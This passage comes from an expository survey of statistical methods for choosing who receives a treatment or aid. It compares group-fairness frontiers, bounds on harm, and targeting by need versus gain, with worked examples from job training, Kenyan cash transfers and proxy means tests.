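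The objectives so far do not depend on which groups people belong to. Viviano and Bradic (2024), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, instead start from the average outcomes of named groups, such as women and men. A rule is on the Pareto frontier if no other rule in the policy class would raise one group's average without lowering another's. The planner finds all such rules and picks the fairest by a chosen measure, such as the size of the gap between the groups.

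In the four-person example, suppose the people with outcomes of 2 and 20 form group A, and those with 4 and 10 form group B.

| Who gets the treatment | Average of group A | Average of group B | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person (2 → 5) | 12.5 | 7 | 5.5 | No |
| Second person (4 → 8) | 11 | 9 | 2 | No |
| Third person (10 → 18) | 11 | 11 | 0 | Yes |
| Fourth person (20 → 30) | 16 | 7 | 9 | Yes |

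Treating the first person is off the frontier because treating the fourth gives group A more and group B the same. Treating the third person likewise beats treating the second. Of the two rules left, treating the third person completely closes the gap between the groups but lowers the population average from 11.5 to 11, or by 4%.

Restricting the choice to the frontier prevents levelling down. A rule that reduced group A's average from 11 to 7 would also close the gap, and a planner who looked only at the gap might accept it. With many possible rules, the planner can trace the frontier by maximising λ × (average of A) + (1 − λ) × (average of B) for a range of weights λ between 0 and 1. The mean-maximising rule is the solution when each group's weight equals its share of the population, so it is also on the frontier. All of the efficiency loss comes from the second step, in which the planner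 moves along the frontier towards the fairest point.

Viviano and Bradic apply the method to admission to a university entrepreneurship programme, with gender as the protected characteristic. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, use the same principle to decide which coal-fired power plants should install scrubbers, devices that remove at least 90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide emissions. They compare death rates in US postcode areas with high and low shares of people eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for low-income people. Wind carries pollution over long distances, so a scrubber at one plant affects both kinds of area, and the planner can't help one group alone. The frontier shows which combinations of benefits are possible.

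The four-person example also shows the main weakness of a group-based rule. The two groups end up with equal averages, but the poorest person still has 2 and the next poorest still has 4. The poorest person is in the group with the higher average, so comparing the groups hides her position. The next poorest person is in the group that the rule favours, but the treatment goes to a richer member of that group. The same can happen in Kim and colleagues' setting, where a poor household in a prosperous postcode area counts as part of the better-off group.

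Other group-based methods equalise treatment instead of outcomes. *Optimal Transport Learning* (2025) uses demographic parity, which requires that the chance of treatment not depend on group membership. Leaving the group variable out of the rule is not enough to achieve parity. *Demographic Parity-aware Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with certain protected characteristics were much less likely to receive welfare benefits under a rule that did not use those characteristics, because other variables were correlated with them. Equal treatment rates don't guarantee that the worst-off benefit, because the rule may still choose the members of each group who gain most.

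### General welfare functions

*Locally Robust Policy Learning* (Terschuur, 2025) extends the doubly robust method of Athey and Wager to a broad class of welfare functions, including those that compare pairs of people, as Gini welfare does.

The class also includes objectives that distinguish between sources of inequality. One penalises only the inequality that circumstances such as parents' education predict. If two people from similar homes earn different amounts, this objective does not penalise the difference, whereas W_α counts it in full. Another concerns mobility between generations. Terschuur's application uses a long-running US household survey to study who should attend preschool. The outcome is adult earnings, and the rule may use parents' education and income.

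This flexibility leaves the planner with a harder ethical choice. To use an objective based on circumstances, the planner must decide which circumstances people are not responsible for, and a longer list makes more of the existing inequality count as unfair. A badly-off person from a privileged home may get no priority under this objective, just as the poorest of the four people gets none when she belongs to the richer group.

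### Comparing the methods

The table below gives each method's fall in the population average relative to the mean-maximising rule. The percentages come from different outcomes and populations, so the JTPA figures are directly comparable only with each other, as are the two HIV trial figures. In the HIV trial, the average falls by 1.3% when the planner sets a modest floor and by 14% when the planner maximises the quantile.

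| Method | What the planner must specify | Does every progressive transfer count as an improvement? | Fall in the population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off average, W_α | The share α | Only if it crosses the cutoff | 5.4% for the bottom quarter (JTPA) |
| Gini welfare | Nothing further | Yes | 1.1% (JTPA) |
| Extended Gini welfare | The parameter k | Yes, if k is above 2 | 3.1% at k = 6 (JTPA) |
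| Highest quantile | The level τ | No, and some count as a loss | 14% for the first quartile (HIV trial) |
| Quantile floor | The level τ and the floor q | No, and some can break the floor | 1.3% for a first quartile of at least 230 (HIV trial) |
| Dominance over no treatment | Nothing further | No, and some can break the condition | None visible by earnings band (JTPA); 4%, the programme's whole gain (simulation) |
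| Fairest rule on the Pareto frontier | The groups and a measure of fairness | No, and some widen the gap between groups | 4% (example with four people) |
| General welfare functions | The full welfare function | Depends on the function | Depends on the function |

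## People with the worst outcomes and people harmed by treatment

When researchers want to protect the "worst" cases, some mean the people with the lowest outcomes and others mean the people the treatment hurts most. These groups can differ because a treatment can harm people who still end up well off and leave others badly off without harming them, so a rule that protects one group can fail the other. The table applies three invented rules to the four people with baseline outcomes of 2, 4, 10 and 20.

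| | Outcomes of the four people | Average of the two lowest outcomes | Average of the two lowest gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 2, 4, 10, 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Rule A | 6, 7, 8, 20 | 6.5 | −1 |
| Rule B | 2, 4, 10, 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Rule C | 4, 2, 10, 20 | 3 | −1 |

Rule A more than doubles the average of the bottom half but takes 2 from the third person, who is in the top half both before and after. Rule B harms nobody but does not help the bottom half. Rule C swaps the first two people's incomes, so W_α is the same as without treatment at every α, even though the second person loses half her income.

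Kallus (2022) notes in *Treatment Effect Risk* that requiring that no point of the outcome distribution gets worse would not prevent such harm. If rule C raised the first person to 5 instead of 4, the outcomes would be 2, 5, 10 and 20, no lower at any rank than before, but the second person would still have lost 2.

### The average gain of the worst-affected

Kallus lines people up by gain instead of outcome and averages the lowest fraction α:

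T_α(π) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F_δ⁻¹(t) dt, with δ = Y(π) − Y(0)

Here δ is a person's gain, her outcome under the rule minus her baseline outcome, and F_δ⁻¹(t) is the gain of the person a fraction t of the way through the population when people are ordered from smallest gain to largest. T_α is also the lowest average gain of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population. The last column of the table gives T_α at α = 0.5.

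The change in W_α under a rule is at least T_α, so a rule whose T_α is not negative cannot lower W_α. The people in the bottom α after treatment are one group of that size, so their average gain is at least T_α. Their average baseline outcome is at least the W_α without treatment, and adding the two gives the result. A rule can still raise W_α when T_α is negative, as rule A does.

### Why a trial cannot measure harm

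Suppose a trial finds that 50% of applicants offered training have a job a year later, as do 50% of those not offered training. Two very different populations of 100 applicants fit this result.

| Applicants who would have a job | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the offer | 50 | 0 |
| In neither case | 50 | 0 |
| Only with the offer | 0 | 50 |
| Only without the offer | 0 | 50 |

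The offer harms nobody in the first population and half the people in the second. If a job counts as 1, T at α = 0.5 is 0 in the first and −1 in the second. A larger trial would measure the two 50% figures more precisely, but it would not reveal how the outcomes pair up within individuals, because each applicant either gets the offer or doesn't.

If a fraction p₁ of people succeed with treatment and p₀ without it, the share harmed can be anything from p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. For yes-or-no outcomes, these bounds also limit T_α. *What's the Harm?* (2022) gives a formula under which T_α = −(share harmed)/α for any α from the share harmed up to the share who do not benefit.

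An analyst can narrow the range by assuming something about how the two outcomes are related. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) limits their correlation, on the grounds that the widest bounds hold only in extreme populations. If applicants who would find work without the offer are at least as likely as others to find it with the offer, the share harmed in the example is at most 25%. That assumption sounds reasonable for job training, but the trial cannot test it.

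### Kallus's bounds

A trial does reveal the average gain of people with the same characteristics, τ(x). Kallus proves that

T_α(individual gains) ≤ T_α(average gains)

Suppose two groups are equally large. In group A, half the people lose 5 and half gain 3, so the average gain is −1. In group B, half lose 1 and half gain 7, so the average gain is 3. If we use group averages, the worst-affected half is group A, and T is −1. If we use individual gains, the worst-affected half is everyone who loses 5 or 1, and T is −3. As with W_α, using group averages can make T too high but never too low.

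If this upper bound is negative, the agency knows that a group of that size loses on average. A positive upper bound does not show that nobody is harmed. That requires a lower bound, which depends on how much gains vary among people with the same characteristics. In one version, T_α is below the upper bound by at most the average standard deviation of gains within groups, divided by 2α. The standard deviation is 4 in both groups, so at α = 0.5, T_α must be between −5 and −1. An analyst cannot observe this standard deviation, but it is never more than the sum of the standard deviations of the treated and untreated outcomes, which she can estimate.

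The upper bound holds even if the analyst predicts poorly who gains least, because the group she picks gains at least as much on average as the group she should have picked. She still needs accurate treatment probabilities or accurate outcome predictions, as she does when estimating W_α.

### Job counselling in France

Kallus applies the bounds to a large French experiment that assigned unemployed people to standard services or to intensive counselling from a public or private agency. In the case study, a government that already offers the private programme considers replacing it with the public one. The outcome is whether a person finds work within six months.

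The switch raises re-employment by an estimated 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8), which a policymaker might accept, especially if the public programme were cheaper. Kallus also groups people by characteristics such as age, education and work experience, and finds with 90% confidence that the switch lowers average re-employment among the worst-affected 56%.

The estimates imply that about 25% of people find work under the private programme. Nobody else has a job to lose, so the switch can harm at most that share. The 56% is therefore not the share of people who lose a job, and it may also include groups with small gains that other groups' losses outweigh.

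The finding also depends on which characteristics the agency records. When these are only age, dropping out of high school, African origin and living in the Paris region, Kallus detects no significant harm. W_α at α = 0.5 would not reveal any harm either, because about three-quarters of people are still out of work after six months under either programme, so the bottom half's average is zero under both.

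### Rules based on quantiles of the gain

Kallus's bounds help an agency judge a proposed change. Cui and Han (2025), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, instead build treatment rules from individual gains. For people with characteristics x, let Q_t(x) be the gain that a fraction t of them fall below. The rule maximises

E[π(X) · Q_t(X)]

If the agency can use any rule, it treats every group in which Q_t(x) is at least zero. At t = 0.25, which Cui and Han call prudent, it treats a group only if about three-quarters or more of its members would not lose. At t = 0.5, it follows the majority, as if the members had each voted on their own treatment. At t = 0.75, which they call negligent, it treats a group even if only a quarter of its members would gain.

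Suppose treatment would cost nine people in a group $1,000 each and bring the tenth $20,000. The agency would treat the group under the mean-maximising rule, because the average gain is $1,100, but not under the majority rule, because the median gain is −$1,000. But a quantile of gains, like a quantile of outcomes, does not depend on how bad things are below it. At t = 0.25, the agency would treat a group in which 80% gain a dollar and 20% lose everything.

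Q_t(x) depends on the unknown pairing of outcomes, so Cui and Han calculate its lowest and highest possible values, L and U. If both have the same sign, the decision is clear. If L is negative and U is positive, they minimise the largest possible regret by treating the group if U is further from zero than L. An agency that can use a lottery can reduce that regret further by treating with probability U/(U − L).

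To narrow the interval, they assume positive dependence, which means roughly that people who would do well with treatment also tend to do well without it. This holds if a single underlying trait, such as general health, links the two outcomes and having more of it never lowers either. In their simulations with 1,000 people and t = 0.25, when the assumption holds in the population, the yes-or-no rule makes the right decision in 100% of samples if it uses the assumption and 31.5% if it doesn't. In a population where the assumption fails, the figures are 6.5% and 86%.

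Cui and Han apply the rules to 5,735 critically ill patients, of whom 2,184 received a right heart catheter, a diagnostic procedure that earlier research had linked to lower survival. The outcome is the number of days until death, up to 30. As expected, the rule for t = 0.75 recommends the catheter more often than the others. In both these data and the JTPA data, the median rule and the rule based on average gains mostly agree, so a few extreme gains do not seem to drive the average. Cui and Han show whom each rule would treat but do not estimate the resulting loss in average survival or earnings.

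The JTPA results also show that individual decisions are fragile. Of six workers with printed intervals for t = 0.25, four get a different decision when the analyst assumes positive dependence. One worker's interval runs from −8.07 to 0.40 without the assumption, so the rule denies her training. With the assumption it runs from −0.37 to 0.45, so the rule offers it. An extra assumption should only narrow an interval, but for two of the six workers the intervals with and without it do not overlap, so errors in estimation or computation must be large.

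Cui and Han also propose objectives for people who start badly off. One replaces Q_t(x) with the average gain among people whose baseline outcome is below a fixed cutoff, and another uses a quantile of the gain among those people. Unlike W_α, these objectives leave out people whom treatment pushes below the cutoff. As printed, they also weight each group by its total size instead of its number of badly-off members, which matters when places are limited. A third variant averages the lowest gains within each group. All three depend on the unknown pairing of outcomes, so they need the same bounds.

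### Capping harm while maximising the average

An agency can also aim for the best average outcome while limiting harm. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, cap the probability that a rule treats someone whom the treatment would harm. With a cap of 5%, the rule harms at most 50 of every 1,000 new people on average. For yes-or-no outcomes in a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds at any sample size and needs no model of the outcome.

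*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) shows how to choose whom to treat under such a cap. The agency divides each group's average gain by the largest share of the group that treatment could harm, then treats groups from the highest ratio down until it reaches the cap.

| | Success without treatment | Success with treatment | Average gain | Largest possible share harmed | Ratio |
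|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| Group 2 | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8 |

Suppose the groups are equally large, nobody has treatment yet, and the cap on harm is 5% of the population. Treating all of group 2 uses half the cap, and the rest covers only a third of group 1. The overall success rate rises from 35% to 63%, compared with 80% if the agency treated everyone, so the cap loses more than a third of the possible gain. A limit on harm can therefore work against the worst-off, since everyone left untreated here is in group 1, which has the worse prospects and the larger average gain from treatment.

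### A duty not to harm, or final outcomes only

Scauda and colleagues discuss an example by Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would otherwise have lived. If treatment is scarce, Scauda and colleagues consider it uncontroversial to treat women first.

The case for a duty not to harm is that the 21% die because of something the planner did, and saving other men does not compensate them. Jin and Egami add that an automated rule may repeat its decisions on a large scale, so public trust requires an explicit limit on harm. A planner who accepts the duty has to choose how much harm to tolerate, what to assume about the pairing of outcomes, and which default to measure harm against. In the French case, the people who would gain from a switch to the public programme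 would lose from a switch back, so the duty favours whichever programme came first.

A planner who looks only at final outcomes needs none of these choices. She would treat the men too, since treating 100 men saves 49 and kills 21. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, conclude that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under rules that give extra weight to harm. They also object that nobody can check whether such a rule worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient otherwise. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) proves that, under the usual assumptions, data can determine a rule's expected loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. A penalty for harm that depends on both outcomes together does not have this form.

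Counting the people harmed can also produce a circular ranking. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe three hypothetical options for tuberculosis and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

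At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever the new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so a planner who compares averages would be indifferent. Comparing every option with one fixed default prevents this cycle, but the ranking then depends on the default.

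Sarvet and Stensrud describe another definition of harm that trial data can support, under which a treatment harms a patient if it lowers the average outcome of people with the same known characteristics. A planner who may use any rule can meet this standard without lowering total welfare, because maximising the average already leaves such groups untreated. Meeting the standard can lower total welfare if the rules available to her are too coarse to exclude only those groups.

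## Choosing the poorest or those who gain most: evidence from aid and employment programmes

Few real programmes maximise W_α. Most predict how badly off each person or household is, rank people by that prediction and treat the neediest first until the places run out. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use a proxy means test for this, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026). The test uses a statistical model to estimate a household's consumption from things an interviewer can record quickly, such as the roofing material, the number of children and whether the family owns a radio. Some employment offices similarly rank job seekers by their risk of staying unemployed.

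An agency that ranks people by need treats the poorest even if the treatment does little for them or harms them. A worst-off rule instead ranks people by their contribution below the cutoff η, which depends on both their starting point and their gain. If everyone gains the same amount, the poorest have the largest contribution at every η, so the two methods choose the same people. Choosing the poorest then does not reduce total welfare, because a place adds the same amount whoever gets it.

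A need-based programme can achieve less than hoped because the poorest gain little from it, the agency misjudges who is poorest, or there are too few places. The table illustrates each problem using the four people with baseline outcomes of 2, 4, 10 and 20, who would gain 3, 4, 8 and 10 from treatment.

| Places and method | Who gets treatment | Total gain | Average of the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
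| One place, ranking by gain | Fourth | 10 | 3 |
| One place, ranking by need | First | 3 | 4.5 |
| One place, worst-off rule at α = 0.5 | Second | 4 | 5 |
| One place, ranking by need, but mistaking the third person for the poorest | Third | 8 | 3 |
| Two places, ranking by need | First and second | 7 | 6.5 |

Ranking by need instead of gain reduces the total gain from 10 to 3. Mistaking the third person for the poorest removes the whole benefit to the bottom half but raises the total gain to 8, so a targeting error doesn't necessarily reduce total welfare. Adding a second place helps the bottom half more than any improvement in choosing who gets the first. An agency that sees only that its poorest clients are still poor can't tell which of these problems it has.

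### An experiment with cash in Kenya

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, ask whether the poorest households are also the ones that gain most from cash. They use a randomised experiment run with GiveDirectly, a charity Niehaus co-founded, in 653 villages in rural western Kenya. Households with thatched roofs, 35% to 40% of the total, were eligible, and in treated villages every eligible household received $1,000 in three instalments. At Kenyan prices this was worth $1,871, or about 75% of average annual household spending. (The other Kenyan figures below are also adjusted for local prices.) Interviewers visited households between 9 and 31 months after the transfers were due to start.

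The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households and uses 16 characteristics recorded beforehand, of the kind found in proxy means tests. With cross-fitting over five folds, it has four steps:

1. Train a random forest to predict consumption per person without the transfer.
2. Train a causal forest, a version designed to predict treatment effects, to predict how much the transfer would raise the household's total consumption.
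3. Within each fold, label the half with the lowest predicted consumption as the poorest and the half with the largest predicted gains as the highest-gain.
4. Compare treated and untreated households within each group to measure its actual gain, instead of relying on the predictions that selected the group.

Haushofer and colleagues average the results over 150 random splits.

| | All eligible households | Poorest half | Highest-gain half |
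|---|---|---|---|
| Annual consumption per person without the transfer | $729 | $503 | $911 |
| Gain in the household's annual consumption | $310 | $247 | $405 |
| People in the household | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Respondent is a widow | 18% | 36% | 12% |

Only 26% of the poorest half are also in the highest-gain half, compared with about 50% if need and gain were unrelated. Giving the money to the poorest half produces a 39% smaller increase in consumption than giving it to the highest-gain half, and a 20% smaller increase than a lottery among all eligible households.

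With places for half the households, an agency that cares about the bottom half can treat all of them, so ranking by need comes close to the worst-off rule at α = 0.5. The Kenyan figures therefore give a rough efficiency cost for that rule of about $79 per eligible household, which is 39% of the extra consumption but only 3% of average household spending.

### Large households and uncertain gains

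Much of the conflict comes from household size, which is the best predictor of both need and gain. Every household received the same sum, but the highest-gain households have twice as many members. Dividing each group's gain by its average household size gives about $83 per person in the poorest half and $67 in the highest-gain half. A transfer to a large household still raises total consumption more, because it reaches more people. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a large household can more easily spare someone for a risky but profitable venture.

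The choice of outcome matters for the same reason. On an index of food security, based mainly on how often people skipped meals or went to bed hungry, the poorest half gained about as much as the highest-gain half. The number of skipped meals doesn't rise with household size, so the index behaves like a measure per person. When the outcome is the household's total food consumption, choosing the poorest again conflicts with choosing those who gain most.

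The evidence for the conflict is also weaker than the averages suggest. The 95% interval for the difference in consumption gains runs from $268 in favour of the highest-gain half to $31 in favour of the poorest. A separate test rejects the hypothesis that every household's consumption rose by the same amount. The same test gives no sign that gains differ between households for assets (gains of $154 and $188) or income ($79 and $94).

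A planner who used ordinary regression instead of forests might have missed the conflict, because regression places 59% of the poorest half in the highest-gain half. It also predicts that the households it would choose for a moderately redistributive planner gain $815 each, but they actually gain $346, compared with $439 for the households the forests choose. The regression method predicts consumption with and without the transfer separately, then subtracts. If untreated households of some type happened to have a bad year, that type looks both needy and responsive to the transfer. Noise alone can therefore produce a negative correlation between estimated gains and baseline outcomes, which makes that correlation less useful as a diagnostic.

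### How much more a poor person's dollar has to count

To find out which households a planner should choose, Haushofer and colleagues add up a utility function over people:

U(c) = (1 − e^(−ac)) / a

An extra dollar is worth e^(−ac), where c is a person's annual consumption and a higher a means a stronger preference for helping the poor. A dollar for someone who consumes $503 a year is therefore worth e^(408a) times as much as one for someone who consumes $911. The planner can treat any half of the eligible households.

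| Value of a | Worth of a dollar at $503 relative to one at $911 | Share of the poorest half treated | Share of the highest-gain half treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 455 | 96% | 29% |

The central case is a = 0.001, close to what people's choices in a Nairobi laboratory imply. A planner with this preference divides the places almost evenly between the poorer and the better-off half. To give more than nine-tenths of them to the poorest half, she has to value a dollar about 20 times as much at $503 as at $911. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, therefore conclude that choosing households by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner is extremely redistributive. (The 2022 draft put the share of the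 poorest half treated at a = 0.015 at 36% instead of 96%, so anyone citing these shares should use the published ones.)

That conclusion applies to a planner who can combine predictions of need and gain freely. If the only options are the poorest half and the highest-gain half, a much weaker preference for the poor is enough to justify choosing the poorest half. The highest-gain half gains 1.64 times as much, so on these averages the poorest half is the better choice if a dollar to it counts more than 1.64 times as much as a dollar to the highest-gain half. Logarithmic utility, a common and fairly mild assumption, gives a ratio of 911/503, or 1.8, which is above that threshold. An agency that has never run a trial can't predict gains and may have to choose between ranking by need and holding a lottery. It should prefer ranking by need if it values a dollar to the poorest half more than about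 1.26 times as much as a dollar to the average household.

The table also has no ratios between 1.5 and 21, because the published values of the parameter *a* skip that range. Many people's answers would probably fall within it, since they would say that a dollar is worth three or five times as much to the poorer person.

The calculations also leave out the effect on neighbours, although the same experiment found that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Haushofer and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which households benefit most from their neighbours' transfers, and the experiment can't show whose spending helps neighbours most. Haushofer and colleagues also warn that ranking by gain would tend to pass over widows and households with few working-age adults. These households may need a different kind of help, or help for longer.

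Evidence from other countries is mixed. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study of a cash programme in Niger that found no conflict between need and gain, and another that found village chiefs in Malawi gave farm inputs to households with higher returns than those a proxy means test would have selected. They also cite Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, who inferred the preferences that would justify a Mexican transfer programme's choices and found that those preferences gave weight to both need and impact. The two aims conflict less in the college data described earlier.

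### How proxy means tests miss the poor

An agency that wants to serve the poorest must first identify them. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) cites error rates for a basic proxy means test in nine African countries. On average, 37% of the households that the test classified as poor were not poor (the inclusion error), and the test missed 72% of poor households (the exclusion error).

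These two rates imply that the test misses poor households mostly because it selects too few households overall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 households are poor. The test finds 28% of them, or 56. Since 37% of the households it selects are not poor, it must select about 89. Even if all 89 were poor, the other 111 poor households would still miss out. So about three-quarters of the 144 exclusions arise because the test selects too few households, and the other 33 because it selects the wrong ones. It selects too few because its predictions cluster around the average, which leaves few households with predicted consumption below the poverty line. An agency with money for 200 households could reduce exclusion without new data by selecting the 200 with the lowest predictions, though more of its recipients would probably be non-poor.

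Yamin looks for a better way to use the same predictions when the agency can vary the size of the transfer. The aim is to bring incomes as close as possible to the poverty line, with larger shortfalls counting disproportionately. For household i, the loss is

(z − yᵢ − τᵢ)²

where z is the poverty line, yᵢ is income and τᵢ is the transfer. If the agency knew everyone's income, it would raise the poorest households to a common level. With the four baseline outcomes, a poverty line of 10 and a budget of 6, it would give 4 to the first person and 2 to the second, bringing both to 6.

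Agencies usually treat estimated incomes as exact, which gives too much money to households whose estimates are low partly through error. Suppose true incomes average 8 with a standard deviation of 3, both true incomes and estimation errors follow bell curves, and two households have estimated incomes of 2. If the first estimate has a standard error of 3, the best guess of that household's income is 5, halfway to the average. If the second has a standard error of 1, the best guess is 2.6. Against a threshold of 10, the likely shortfalls are 5 and 7.4 instead of 8 for both, so the household with the more precise estimate should get more money. Yamin's method, called empirical Bayes, makes a similar correction but learns the distribution of incomes from the data instead of assuming a bell curve.

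In simulations with household surveys from nine African countries, the corrected transfers reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual ones, with the same budget and predictions. Poverty reduction improved much less. The corrected rule achieved the same average reduction in the poverty gap with 6.7% less spending, because it replaces some large transfers with smaller ones to more households.

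| Method | Share of the attainable reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, estimates treated as exact | 14.6% |
| Flexible machine-learning model, estimates treated as exact | 20.7% |
| Ordinary regression, estimates corrected for uncertainty | 24.5% |
| Perfect knowledge of consumption | 100% |

Correcting for uncertainty helped more than switching to a better predictive model, and it requires no extra interviews, but it achieved only a quarter of the attainable improvement. The loss function penalises transfers that lift a household above the poverty line, although an agency might not mind such transfers. When Yamin dropped that penalty, the results barely changed in seven of the nine countries.

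These simulations measure only who is poor and by how much. They assume that every dollar transferred raises a household's income by a dollar, so they can't show a conflict between need and gain like the one in Kenya.

### Better predictions or more places

With a small budget, an agency may reach more of the worst-off by adding places than by improving its predictions. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues build on a 2025 model by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo in which true and predicted need follow a joint bell curve. The agency serves the people with the highest predicted need and aims to reach as many of the truly worst-off as possible. The next table applies the model with the worst-off fifth of the population as the target group. In the middle column, the predictions explain 25% of the variation in need.

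| Places, as a share of the population | Worst-off people reached with these predictions | Worst-off people reached with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 25% |
| 10% | 26% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% | 100% |

A programme with places for 5% of the population can reach at most a quarter of the worst-off, however good its predictions. Doubling its places achieves about as much as making its predictions perfect. Adding places for another 1% of the population is worth about as much as explaining another 10 percentage points of the variation in need. That figure falls to about 3 points when there are places for 20% of the population, and to 1.4 when there are places for half. Better prediction is therefore more valuable relative to extra places in larger programmes, though an agency also has to compare the prices of the two.

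Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compute the same trade-off for a hypothetical German scheme that gives extra support to job seekers at high risk of being unemployed for a year or more. They train a model on administrative records from 2010 and 2011 and test it on 86,692 records from 2015. The records cover personal details, the person's status just before becoming unemployed, the last job, earlier employment, and past dealings with the employment agency.

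Most of the improvement in targeting comes from the agency's own records of a person's history, including earlier unemployment and benefit claims. The other four groups of records add little, so a simple rule based on past unemployment might do nearly as well as the full model. The cost of linking each group is unknown, so Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume for illustration that it equals the cost of programme places for another 5% of job seekers. At that price, a small programme should pay for the most informative records first and then spend mainly on places.

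This scheme counts support as a success whenever it goes to someone who would have been unemployed for a long time, whether or not it shortens their unemployment. If people with long histories of unemployment are the hardest to help, both better predictions and more programme places could direct money to those who gain least.

Whether individual predictions are worth having depends on the programme. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research suggesting that early-warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without predicting each student's risk. They also cite a study of eviction prevention in which choosing individuals worked substantially better than choosing neighbourhoods.

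### Surveys or transfers in Ethiopia

Interviews are often the main cost of prediction in a poverty programme. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulate an Ethiopian programme using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households, about a third of them below the international poverty line of $3 a day. Each transfer is $100 a year, each interview costs $13, and the agency has no individual information about households it hasn't interviewed. At the start, the agency has interviewed 20% of households and has money for transfers to 5%.

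This agency interviews 200 out of 1,000 households and pays 50. It spends $2,600 on interviews and $5,000 on transfers, so about a third of the budget goes on finding recipients.

If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, this division is about right. An extra transfer does far more good than an extra interview but costs nearly eight times as much, so both do about as much good for the money. As the budget grows, the agency should expand both together.

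The answer changes if the utility function makes a dollar worth eight times as much to a household with half the consumption. The agency should then spend much of its initial budget on interviews. The likely reason is that it has interviewed few of the very poorest households. Of 1,000 households, about 330 are poor, and about 66 of those are among the 200 that the agency has interviewed. That is more than enough to fill 50 places with poor households if the predictions are good, but the agency has interviewed only about ten of the 50 very poorest.

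A planner who maximises W_α at α = 0.33 is in nearly the same position as the agency that counts poor households. A $100 transfer to any household in the bottom third adds the same amount to that group's total, unless it lifts the household over the cutoff. Extra interviews therefore have limited value to her as long as the agency already knows of enough poor households to fill its places. She would value extra interviews more with a smaller α, because fewer of the households already interviewed would be in her target group.

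The agency must also choose how much to pay each recipient. With the second utility function and interviews fixed at 20% of households, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that an agency with a small budget should make larger payments to fewer people. Above a certain budget, it should switch abruptly to smaller payments for many more people. If the agency can also buy more interviews, it should increase the number of recipients and the size of payments more gradually as its budget grows.

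## How to choose the share, and whether lost income is lost welfare

The efficiency costs so far are measured in dollars, wages or consumption. Counting them as lost welfare assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which Fan and colleagues describe as utility being linear in the outcome. Most economists doubt this for money. Under the mean-maximising rule, the bottom quarter of JTPA applicants would earn an average of about $15 a month and the top fifth about $1,500. An extra $50 would probably do much more for someone in the bottom quarter. If money has diminishing marginal utility, a rule can lower total earnings and still raise total welfare.

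### Inequality aversion and the job-training figures

The economist Anthony Atkinson put a number on this with a parameter ε, called inequality aversion. The utility of an income y is

U(y) = y^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), or log y when ε = 1

An extra dollar is then worth y^(−ε) to someone with income y, so halving her income multiplies the value of her next dollar by 2^ε. At ε = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. At ε = 1, it is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, and at ε = 2, four times as much.

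To compare distributions, the planner finds the income that would give the same average utility if everyone had it. For the four people with 2, 4, 10 and 20, this equal-share income is 9 at ε = 0 and about 6.3 at ε = 1. The Atkinson index of inequality is the proportion by which the equal-share income falls short of the mean, which is about 30% at ε = 1.

The rank bands from the JTPA estimates allow a rough version of this calculation. Treat everyone in a band as earning the band's average, and take the change in log earnings when the bottom-quarter rule replaces the mean-maximising rule:

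| Rank | Change in log earnings | Multiplied by the band's share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | +0.159 | +0.0397 |
| 25–30% | −0.020 | −0.0010 |
| 30–40% | −0.047 | −0.0047 |
| 40–50% | −0.062 | −0.0062 |
| 50–80% | −0.053 | −0.0158 |
| 80–100% | −0.061 | −0.0121 |

The bottom band gains 0.0397 and the others lose 0.0398, so a planner with log utility would be almost indifferent between the two rules, even though one costs $900 per applicant. A planner only slightly more averse to inequality would prefer the bottom-quarter rule. The next table gives the equal-share income at several values of ε and includes the rule for the bottom 30%.

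| ε | Mean-maximising rule | Rule for the bottom 25% | Rule for the bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
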